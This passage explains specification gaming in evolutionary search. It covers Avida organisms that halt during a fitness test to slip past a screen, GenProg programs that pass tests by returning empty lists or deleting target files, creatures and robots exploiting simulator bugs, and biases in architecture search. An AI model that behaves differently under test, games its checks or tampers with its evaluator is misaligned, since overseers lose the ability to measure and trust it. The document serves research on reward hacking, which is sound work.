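So the network skips an item straight after a reward and eats in every other case. If the first item is food, the network eats it, skips the poison that follows, eats the next food, and never makes a mistake. If the first item is poison, the network eats it and gets a punishment, then eats the food that follows and makes no further mistakes. A lifetime in the published experiment had 120 items, so if food and poison alternated, this network would get at least 119 right, or 99%.

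Now suppose each item is equally likely to be food or poison, whatever came before. The last reward then carries no information about the next item, so the network is right 50% of the time, the same as if it ate everything.

The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order. In the published experiment, each network saw two nutritious and two poisonous items a day. This leaves a weak pattern, because once one of the foods has appeared, two of the other three items are poisonous. There are six possible orders of food (F) and poison (P). If the one-connection network begins the day by eating, it makes four correct decisions with FPFP, three with FPPF or PFPF, and one with each of the other three orders. That is 13 out of 24, or 54%. It gets the same total if it begins the day by skipping.

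A gain of four percentage points above chance was too small to spoil the experiment. Eating everything or nothing scores 0.5, but the median score in the more successful of the two main versions was 0.94, which networks could reach only by learning.

That version also selected for having few connections. In the pump example, a penalty on connections led to an empty network, but here it helped. The networks had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 without this pressure, and scored 0.94 instead of 0.78. But Ellefsen and colleagues had made the number of connections a secondary goal, which affected selection with a probability of only 0.75. When they raised it to 1, selection reduced connections even when this hurt performance, and the networks did worse than those evolved without the pressure.

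A similar problem came up when Ellefsen and colleagues measured forgetting by the percentage of its knowledge that a network keeps. A network that never learned anything has nothing to forget, so it appears to have a perfect memory. Many of the networks evolved without a connection cost had failed to learn in at least one of the two simulated seasons. The researchers therefore compared only the 50 best runs out of 100 from each version. They used the percentage only for analysis, not for selection. If it had been the fitness function, networks that learned nothing would have received the top score.

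### Organisms that stopped during the test

Avida is a world of self-copying programs, called digital organisms, which have no neural networks. They receive numbers as input and can evolve to perform tasks with them, such as adding two numbers (Discover, 2005). An organism that performs a task replicates faster.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Wilke, Ofria and colleagues, studied which digital organisms win when mutations are frequent. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. But when the two competed, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough, because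 mutations harmed it less.

Charles Ofria wanted to separate the benefit of robustness from the benefit of performing tasks, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Each time an organism mutated, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

This screen gave Avida something like an explicit fitness function. It was set up to remove mutants that were faster in the test, but the aim was to stop organisms from getting faster at all.

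Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to halt when they received those inputs, so the screen didn't detect that they replicated faster elsewhere.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms stopped replicating during the test. In Discover's slightly different account, they stopped processing numbers, which would also have hidden any speed they gained from performing tasks. Both accounts use the phrase "play dead", but doing so requires only code that stops when a certain number arrives.

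Such code need not be an advantage by itself, but it lets a line of organisms keep later improvements that the screen would otherwise remove. A mutant that inherits the code also halts in the test, however fast it is elsewhere, so its measured rate is zero and the screen lets it through. A single gap in the test could therefore hide any number of improvements.

Ofria next gave the test inputs the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Now the organisms used the randomness to perform tasks only some of the time.

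They could pass by chance because the system tested a mutant only once, when the mutation occurred. Suppose a task doubles an organism's speed, and a new kind of mutant performs it half the time. Out of 100 such mutants, the test catches 50 and misses the rest. The survivors replicate 1.5 times as fast as ordinary organisms on average, and the system doesn't test their exact copies.

| Time, in doublings of ordinary organisms | Descendants of 100 ordinary organisms | Descendants of the 50 surviving mutants |
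|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The mutants have made up their losses after two doublings, and after four they outnumber the ordinary organisms by two to one. The table leaves out later mutations and limits on space. Each new mutation would trigger another test and reduce the advantage, particularly at a high mutation rate. But a single trial can't measure an average speed, and an organism that was lucky in the trial kept its advantage afterwards.

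The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer behave differently during a test, because there was no separate test. A single lucky result also counted for much less, because the monitoring continued.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

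Ofria knew exactly what he wanted to prevent but had difficulty measuring it. In many other cases, the missing requirement was so familiar to experts that they didn't think to state it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2020 journal version of Lehman and colleagues' collection, calls such a requirement an "unarticulated constraint" and describes similar failures in other kinds of machine learning. The following cases involve no neural networks.

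GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. A user supplies tests, and a candidate repair's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, the evolved version passed the tests by returning an empty list every time.

The tests checked whether the output was in order. For a list $y_1, \dots, y_n$, that means

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1$$

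An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so no pair can be out of order. A complete test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues explain that people write tests with human programmers in mind, who would hardly think of fixing a sorting program by throwing away the numbers.

In another project, the fitness function limited each candidate's processor time to stop runaway programs. The researchers wanted programs that finished, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever. These stayed within the limit because a sleeping program does no computation.

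A third experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, but they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the evaluator gave perfect scores when the files were missing.

This case differs from the others because deleting the files gave every candidate a perfect score. The program that deleted them therefore gained no advantage, and selection no longer favoured good programs over bad ones. In all three projects, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviour, and eventually obtained properly repaired programs.

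Physical designs can go wrong in the same way. Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a lens system. An earlier study, using a different kind of optimisation, had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design was twice as good and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A maximum thickness would have ruled it out, but presumably human lens designers had never needed to be given one.

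Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to try to work out what lay underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The evolved layouts scored very well, but they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them. The criterion may have worked well for comparing plausible layouts, but the algorithm could also propose layouts that a geologist would never have considered.

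William Punch and a group of physicists had a similar problem when they looked for a new low-energy carbon structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and the algorithm searched for arrangements with low energy under that model. It found one with all the atoms at the same point in space.

The physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the violation. The algorithm's only information about physics was the energies the model calculated, and the model had given an excellent score to an impossible arrangement of atoms. The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer overlap, and Punch's team ran the search again. The new results also had very low energies, but they broke a different physical law. The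 physicists then ended the collaboration.

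## What evolves when the simulator or the hardware has flaws?

In Punch's search for carbon structures, the flaw was in the model that calculated the energy. In such cases the score may be well chosen, but the evaluator doesn't match the world the experimenter had in mind. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction for machine learning in general, between systems that game the training signal and systems that break constraints their developers thought the environment imposed.

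Researchers often begin in a simulator because it usually runs much faster than real time, which allows many more generations. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in reality the "reality gap". An engineer who tests one sensible design may never notice this gap, but a genetic algorithm is more likely to expose it because it tests thousands of designs, including many that an engineer would reject.

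### Energy from nothing

A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps. At each step, it calculates the forces on every body and where the bodies will be at the next step. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest available, which treats velocities and forces as constant between steps. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when bodies moved fast.

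A weight on a spring is enough to produce the error. Suppose that the weight has a mass of 1, the spring has a stiffness of 1, and there is no friction. If $x$ is the weight's distance from its resting point and $v$ is its velocity, the spring gives it an acceleration of $-x$. With a time step of $h$, Euler's method gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,x_n$$

The total energy of the weight and spring is $(x^2 + v^2)/2$. In the table, the spring starts out stretched by 1 and each time step is 0.5 seconds.

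| Time (seconds) | Position | Velocity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.781 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.375 | 0.977 |
| 2.0 | −0.4375 | −1.5 | 1.221 |

A real frictionless spring would keep its energy of 0.5 forever, but the simulated one gains energy in the first step. The weight starts at rest, so the program does not move it in that step, though the spring's pull does give it a velocity. The weight now has kinetic energy, while the spring is still fully stretched and has lost no energy.

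Each step in the table multiplies the energy by 1.25. In general the factor is $1 + h^2\omega^2$, where $h$ is the time step in seconds and $\omega$ is the rate of swing in radians per second, so faster swings gain much more energy. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a part that swings once a second grows by about 48% every second, while that of a part that swings five times a second grows by a factor of more than 12,000.

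Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator he described in 1994 used a Runge-Kutta method instead, which samples the forces several times within each step, estimates the error, and adjusts the step length. On the spring in the table, a standard method of this type loses about 0.02% of the energy per step, while Euler's method gains 25%.

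The jumpers benefited from a different fault. Simulators commonly let two bodies overlap slightly before registering a collision, then push them apart. If the push is too strong, the bodies separate with more energy than they had before. In Sims's simulator, a creature could trigger such an error by knocking the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, which threw it into the air. Other creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddles, because of a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. In reality, such blows cancel out and don't move the body. After Sims fixed the errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

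### Robots that coarsened their own simulation

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb, which treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them smaller steps.

This rule let the genotype influence the accuracy of its own evaluation. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long time steps. Between time steps, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out, which supplied free energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

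The length of the time step mattered because a cell could sink further into the ground during a longer step. To use invented numbers, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink at most 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step, but 10 millimetres in a 10-millisecond step. If the simulated ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so it can return up to 100 times as much energy with the longer step.

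Cheney's team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank into the ground less. With only the first two changes, a robot just above the new minimum size would still have been simulated the most coarsely, but would have had less to gain from it.

### A force too large to store

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The software should stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

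Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected it to take many generations. But the search almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found that the force on the hook sometimes overflowed.

If a program sets aside 16 bits for a whole number, the largest value it can store is 65,535. Adding one makes the stored value roll over to 0, like a car's odometer, so a force of 65,636 units would be stored as 100. Feldt's winning controllers braked so violently that the calculated force came out as zero, and the program gave them a perfect score for putting no stress on anything.

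Whole numbers make the simplest example, but Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Today's standard floating-point formats return infinity when a number is too large, which would have earned the same controllers a terrible score. A consistency check could also have caught the error. An aircraft that lands at 60 metres per second and stops within 100 metres must slow down by an average of

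$$\frac{60^2}{2 \times 100} = 18 \text{ metres per second, every second}$$

That is almost twice the acceleration of gravity, so a simulator that reports a short stop and no force has made a mistake somewhere.

The experience led Feldt to propose using evolution deliberately to find software bugs and help engineers work out their requirements. Researchers later recognised this as important early work in what is now called search-based software engineering. In 1998 he reported on 80 evolved controllers for the same brake, each tested on 10,000 cases.

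### Games with bugs

When a neural network learns to play a game, the game's code is part of the evaluator. In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players trained teams of robots whose networks evolved while the game was running. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles.

During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb over the vertical walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, the ready-made software that handled the game's physics. The robots were supposed to get to the other side, and the designers had relied on the engine to make climbing impossible. After the NERO team closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

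An opponent's code can also be part of the evaluator. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was a neural network evolved with SANE, one of the methods in the pole-balancing comparison with NEAT. Its output units used an exponential function so that they could specify squares over a wide range. The network evolved to open with a move extremely far away, and it won many games. The other programs expanded their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

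The exponential function made such moves easy to reach. A unit with a total input of 5 outputs about 148, and if a few changed weights raise the total to 10, it outputs about 22,000. A program that stores every square of a 148 by 148 board needs about 22,000 entries, but a 22,000 by 22,000 board needs 484 million, which was too many for an ordinary computer in 1997. An opponent that listed only the occupied squares would have needed one new entry and could have kept playing.

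#### Nearly a million points in Q*bert

Old Atari games are a common test for programs that learn to play from the pixels on the screen. In one of these games, Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. A team at the University of Freiburg trained a neural network to play it using a simple evolution strategy, a decades-old kind of evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm adds random noise to the network's weights and builds the next version from the variants that score best. Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the network exploited.

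One exploit was already known. Instead of finishing the first level, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but did not deduct a life for the player's own, so the player kept doing this until it reached the limit of 100,000 frames, about 28 minutes of play at 60 frames a second.

The other bug was unknown even to the game's original developers, although they had worked on a different version. After a certain sequence of moves, the player completed the first level but the game did not go on to the second. The platforms began to blink, and the player collected points while moving around with no apparent purpose. It scored nearly a million, so the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The best published score had been around 24,000.

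The researchers asked for points and the game awarded them, so nobody had misprogrammed the score. But they use Atari scores to compare how well different methods learn to play, and a fortyfold improvement from one bug is very little evidence of how well a method learns.

### A chip that used its own physics

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known experiment that tested its candidates on real hardware. The experiment involves no neural network, but it uses an ordinary genetic algorithm and the analysis is unusually thorough.

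Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a computer can quickly rewire by writing new bits to its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could perform a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell.

The circuit had to tell apart square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few external components to time the waves, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

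For each test, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. Fitness was the difference between the averages for the two tones. A circuit that merely connects the input to the output should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But the measuring equipment responded differently to the two tones, by about 0.7%, so such a circuit would have scored a little above zero. The search could not move beyond these circuits until Thompson corrected for the difference.

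The population had 50 members. To form each new generation, the algorithm copied the best member unchanged and bred the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. Each test took five seconds, and the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. An oscilloscope displayed the output throughout the run.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
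| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steadily high for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

#### The cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output, and these paths included about half the cells and wires. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values one at a time and checked whether performance suffered. The circuit needed only 32 cells.

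A few of those 32 cells were not on any path to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit fail badly. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He and Paul Layzell later found that they all lay on or beside the route of signals whose timing was critical, and that changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells.

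Thompson and Layzell could not explain the core of the timing mechanism. The circuit responded within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each pulse, and its response depended on how long the pulse had lasted, but they could not detect any activity in the circuit during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. They guessed that some tiny unintended capacitance in the silicon slowly gained or lost charge.

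This was possible because a logic gate is a small group of transistors with continuously varying voltages. Designers can treat it as a switch between 0 and 1 only if they follow rules such as using a clock to give every gate time to settle. Thompson deliberately did not impose these rules. The gates in his circuit fed back into one another without a clock, so all their physical behaviour could affect the score.

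#### How fragile it was

Thompson reported that the circuit worked perfectly over the whole range of chip temperatures during the run, which stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, similar pulses appeared for the 1 kHz tone. The circuit is often described in more drastic terms, as working only at one temperature and on one chip. Lehman and colleagues, for instance, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab.

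Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. On a second chip of the same model, the circuit again did worse than on the original. The experiment was a success for Thompson, who wanted to see what evolution would do with the full physics of silicon, but a manufacturer who needed a thousand identical copies couldn't have used the circuit.

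As a remedy, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He described such an apparatus in 1998 and called it the Evolvatron.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave on its own. He used a board with programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any combination. The circuit had no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing.

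Transistors rarely oscillate when connected at random. In early trials Layzell gave credit only for oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave some credit for any output at all, even noise:

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency over 20 samples, and $k$ a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples, so a steady signal scores higher. If $f$ was 60 Hz or less, the circuit scored only $a$. Layzell chose that limit so that he wouldn't mistake the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity for oscillation.

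Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that they produced only weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These radio signals were stable for the 2 milliseconds it took to collect the 20 samples, which is enough time for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

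Nobody had put an aerial on the board, so the circuits picked up radio signals through the printed metal tracks that led to an open switch. They were so sensitive that the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near, stayed up while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. Layzell had excluded interference from the mains but not from the computers. Sampling for longer or shielding the board would have lowered these scores. He couldn't simply stop rewarding a strong output, because the search had not got started without that reward.

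Bird and Layzell report several other dependencies of this kind:

- Some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in. They used the measuring instrument itself as a path to 0 volts.
- Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite heavy filtering of the power supply. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, with the iron on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order.
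- Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

### What a real apparatus adds

A simulated circuit cannot pick up radio waves unless someone has written code for them. Bird and Layzell point out that an experimenter must specify how each outside influence changes a simulated sensor's state, and includes only the influences that seem relevant, since a simulation of everything would never finish. The simulation's rules may have consequences that nobody foresaw, as Euler's method did, but every exploit has to result from those rules.

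On a laboratory bench, anything nearby that can change a voltage in a circuit can affect the test, including the instruments and the people. The tracks on a circuit board are meant to carry current, but they also pick up radio waves, store a little charge and change with temperature. Engineers normally protect a design from these influences by limiting how its components may behave. Bird and Layzell accept that similar limits on evolution would make the circuits easier to understand but would rule out unconventional designs such as the evolved radio.

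Work on such chips almost stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the model Thompson had used, because the meaning of its successors' configuration bits was secret. Hobbyists have since decoded the configuration bits of a modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on it.

Whitley and colleagues used the same model to see how much individual chips still differ. They loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip, using a population of 50 over 100 generations, and copied the winner to three others. Two of those chips gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders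 of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled.

Even on its own chip, the winning circuit was a poor oscillator. The equipment had counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, and fitness depended only on how close that count came to the target. The circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. The circuit produced the right number of pulses during the test, but in later measurements its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz.

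## What goes wrong when network architectures are selected by score?

Measuring that oscillator again revealed its flaws. Neural architecture search, which is any automated search for a network's architecture, seldom fails so visibly, because the network it selects is usually good. The search may have passed over a better one, but nobody finds out without training the rejected networks too.

Scoring candidates after brief training, as a proxy for full training, makes these searches practical but can favour networks that learn quickly. When Real and colleagues evolved AmoebaNet, they trained each small candidate for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the enlarged winners for 600.

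### A preference for fast learners

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) looks for a common pattern in five well-known architectures. Evolution produced only one of them, AmoebaNet. Reinforcement learning produced NASNet and ENAS, and search by gradient descent produced DARTS and SNAS. But all five networks are stacks of small cells, and all three kinds of search tend to judge candidates before they are fully trained.

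Each of these cells has two inputs, four or five intermediate nodes, and an output that combines the nodes' results. Each intermediate node takes two earlier results, which can be the cell's inputs or the results of other nodes. Shu and colleagues measure a cell's shape in two ways:

- Depth is the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output.
- Width adds up the intermediate nodes that read the cell's inputs directly. If one node has width $c$, it contributes $c$ when both of its connections come from the cell's inputs, $c/2$ when one does, and nothing when neither does.

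A cell with four intermediate nodes that all read only the inputs has a width of $4c$. Its depth is 2, because every path runs from an input to a node and then to the output. If the second node instead reads the first node and an input, the third reads the first and second, and the fourth reads the second and third, the width falls to $1.5c$ and the depth rises to 5.

| Cell | Width | Greatest possible width | Depth | Smallest possible depth |
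|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 5c | 5c | 2 | 2 |
| ENAS | 5c | 5c | 2 | 2 |
| DARTS | 3.5c | 4c | 3 | 2 |
| AmoebaNet | 4c | 5c | 4 | 2 |

NASNet and ENAS have the widest and shallowest cells possible, which would be unlikely by chance. If each of five nodes takes two different earlier results, there are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 15 = 2,700 ways to wire them, and only one connects every node solely to the cell's inputs.

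AmoebaNet only partly fits the pattern, because its cell is wide but has twice the minimum depth. Shu and colleagues compared each cell with 13 randomly rewired variants. All of AmoebaNet's variants were narrower than the original, but five were shallower.

The researchers made the variants by keeping the operations and the order of the nodes and drawing new connections at random. They trained the originals and the variants on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The originals typically learned faster and more steadily, and the wider and shallower a variant was, the closer it came to matching them. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrower variants of DARTS failed to learn at all. Changing the operations while keeping the connections made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so the originals' advantage seems to come from their wiring.

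Shu and colleagues explain this with two simplified cells that only multiply by weight matrices. In the widest cell, node $i$ computes $W_i x$ directly from the input $x$. In the narrowest, the nodes form a chain, and node $i$ computes $W_i W_{i-1} \cdots W_1 x$. Let $L_i$ be a limit on how sharply the gradient for $W_i$ can change in the wide cell, and let $\lambda_j$ be the most that $W_j$ can stretch a vector. The corresponding limit for the chain is

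$$L_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda_j$$

If three earlier matrices each stretch a vector by up to 1.5, the limit is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as high. The error surface can then be rougher, and gradient descent may need smaller steps. This is a worst-case bound for a toy cell, but plots of the error surfaces of real networks also looked smoother for wide, shallow cells.

Cells that learned faster did not always end up more accurate. After 600 epochs on CIFAR-10, some random variants were more accurate than the original DARTS, ENAS and NASNet cells. The best ENAS variant had a width of only $2c$ and a depth of 6. AmoebaNet, which fitted the pattern least well, was the only cell that none of its variants beat, though 13 variants are a small sample of the hundreds possible.

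In another test, the researchers rewired all five architectures to be as wide and shallow as their search spaces allowed. This table gives the percentage of test images each one got wrong before and after the change. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65 → 2.80 | 17.06 → 16.86 | 31.88 → 32.05 |
| AmoebaNet | 2.76 → 2.91 | 17.55 → 17.28 | 32.22 → 33.16 |
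| ENAS | 2.64 → 2.76 | 16.67 → 16.04 | 30.68 → 31.36 |
| DARTS | 2.67 → 2.73 | 16.41 → 16.15 | 30.58 → 31.33 |
| SNAS | 2.88 → 2.69 | 17.78 → 17.20 | 32.40 → 32.61 |

The change made four of the five worse on CIFAR-10 and all five worse on Tiny-ImageNet, but it made all five better on CIFAR-100. Most of the differences are small. On CIFAR-10, they range from 6 to 19 images out of 10,000, and Shu and colleagues give no margins of error. So if searches do favour fast learners, the loss of accuracy in these cases was a fraction of a percentage point, and there was no loss on CIFAR-100.

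Real and colleagues noticed a related pattern but viewed it more favourably. In all their experiments, evolution favoured cells in which many results go straight to the output. The average number of such connections in the final populations was three standard deviations above the average for random cells. Wide, shallow cells tend to have many of these connections because few of their nodes feed other nodes. When Real and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of these connections, accuracy rose with the number, so the preference may partly reflect a real advantage. Measuring how much of it comes from brief training would require repeating a search with full training and checking whether deeper cells win.

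### One set of weights for every candidate

Even brief training takes a lot of computing time when there are 20,000 candidates. Weight sharing avoids most of that training by training a single super-network that contains every candidate as a part. To score an architecture, the program switches on only the parts that architecture uses and measures its accuracy with the shared weights. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that this reduced the computation needed for a search by several orders of magnitude. Some searches on CIFAR-10 took 0.1 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. The AmoebaNet search took about 3,150 GPU-days.

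Weight sharing saves computation by scoring networks with a proxy that is further from the goal. Xie and colleagues point out that a well-trained super-network does not necessarily yield good networks when its parts are separated. They blame this gap for the instability of weight sharing, in which repeated runs of the same search can produce networks of very different quality.

DARTS optimises one network but gives the user another. During the search, each connection in its super-network applies a weighted mixture of all the possible operations, and gradient descent adjusts the weights of the mixture to reduce the error. DARTS then keeps only the operation with the largest weight on each connection. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (Chen and Hsieh, 2020) reports that a small change to the mixture could cut the super-network's accuracy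 from over 90% to under 10%.

DARTS also tends to choose operations that have no weights, such as the skip connection, which passes data on unchanged. These operations speed up learning, but a network made mostly of them has little capacity to learn anything complicated. Chen and Hsieh developed SDARTS, a version that trains the shared weights to keep working when the mixture changes slightly, and compared it with the original in four reduced search spaces.

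| Search space | DARTS: operations without weights | DARTS: test error on CIFAR-10 | SDARTS: operations without weights | SDARTS: test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.84% | 12.5% | 2.73% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 4.85% | 12.5% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 100% | 3.34% | 12.5% | 2.49% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 7.20% | 0% | 2.87% |

The fourth space included a "noise" operation designed to be harmful, which DARTS failed to reject. These differences are much larger than the ones Shu and colleagues found, but the spaces are also unusually difficult for DARTS. In its standard search space, the error fell only from 3.00% to 2.61%. The best cell there had width $3c$ and depth 4, making it narrower and deeper than the original DARTS cell.

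### Lucky networks

A score can also mislead by chance. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so the same architecture gets a slightly different accuracy each time it is trained. A search that tests many architectures and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep one that scored well partly by luck.

Suppose that 1,000 networks are equally good, with a true accuracy of 94.0%, and that the measured scores vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of 1,000 such scores is expected to be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average:

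$$94.0 + 3.24 \times 0.2 \approx 94.65$$

If the winner is trained again, its expected score is 94.0%, so the search's apparent gain of 0.65 points is an illusion. This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Equally good networks tested | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 94.3% |
| 100 | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.65% |
| 20,000 | 94.8% |

Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 1,000 networks has a true accuracy of 94.3% and the rest are at 94.0%, the better one gets the highest score only about 5% of the time.

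The noise in a real search can be greater than this. Real and colleagues built a simulation in which the noise had a standard deviation of one percentage point, to match what they had observed in neural networks. At that level, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good networks would look 3.2 points better than it is.

#### How aging evolution retests an architecture

Ordinary tournament selection does not recheck a high score. Suppose a lucky network scores 94.65% and joins a population of 100, from which the program draws 25 at a time, allowing repeats. The network has a 22% chance of being in any one draw, and whenever it is drawn it becomes the parent, as long as no other network has overtaken it. If none does, it will have about 2,200 children in 10,000 rounds.

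Aging evolution removes the lucky network after 100 rounds, by which time it has had about 22 children. They inherit its architecture, but each is scored separately. If the mutations don't affect accuracy, the children score 94.0% on average and the parent's advantage disappears. One mutation in 20 changes nothing, so the child's score is a second test of the parent's exact architecture.

Real and colleagues compared the two rules in small experiments with five combinations of dataset and search space. Aging gave significantly better accuracy in all but one, a grey-scale version of ImageNet on which the runs were extremely short. In the two combinations with larger search spaces, every run with aging beat every run without it.

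These results could have another cause, because replacing the population quickly also keeps it more varied. Real and colleagues used the simulation to try to isolate the effect of noise. It evolved strings of bits instead of networks and scored each string by its fraction of zeros plus random noise. There was only one best string and no misleading path on the way to it, so noise was the only difficulty. Aging never did worse, and it did clearly better on long strings. Real and colleagues called this circumstantial evidence and left further tests to others.

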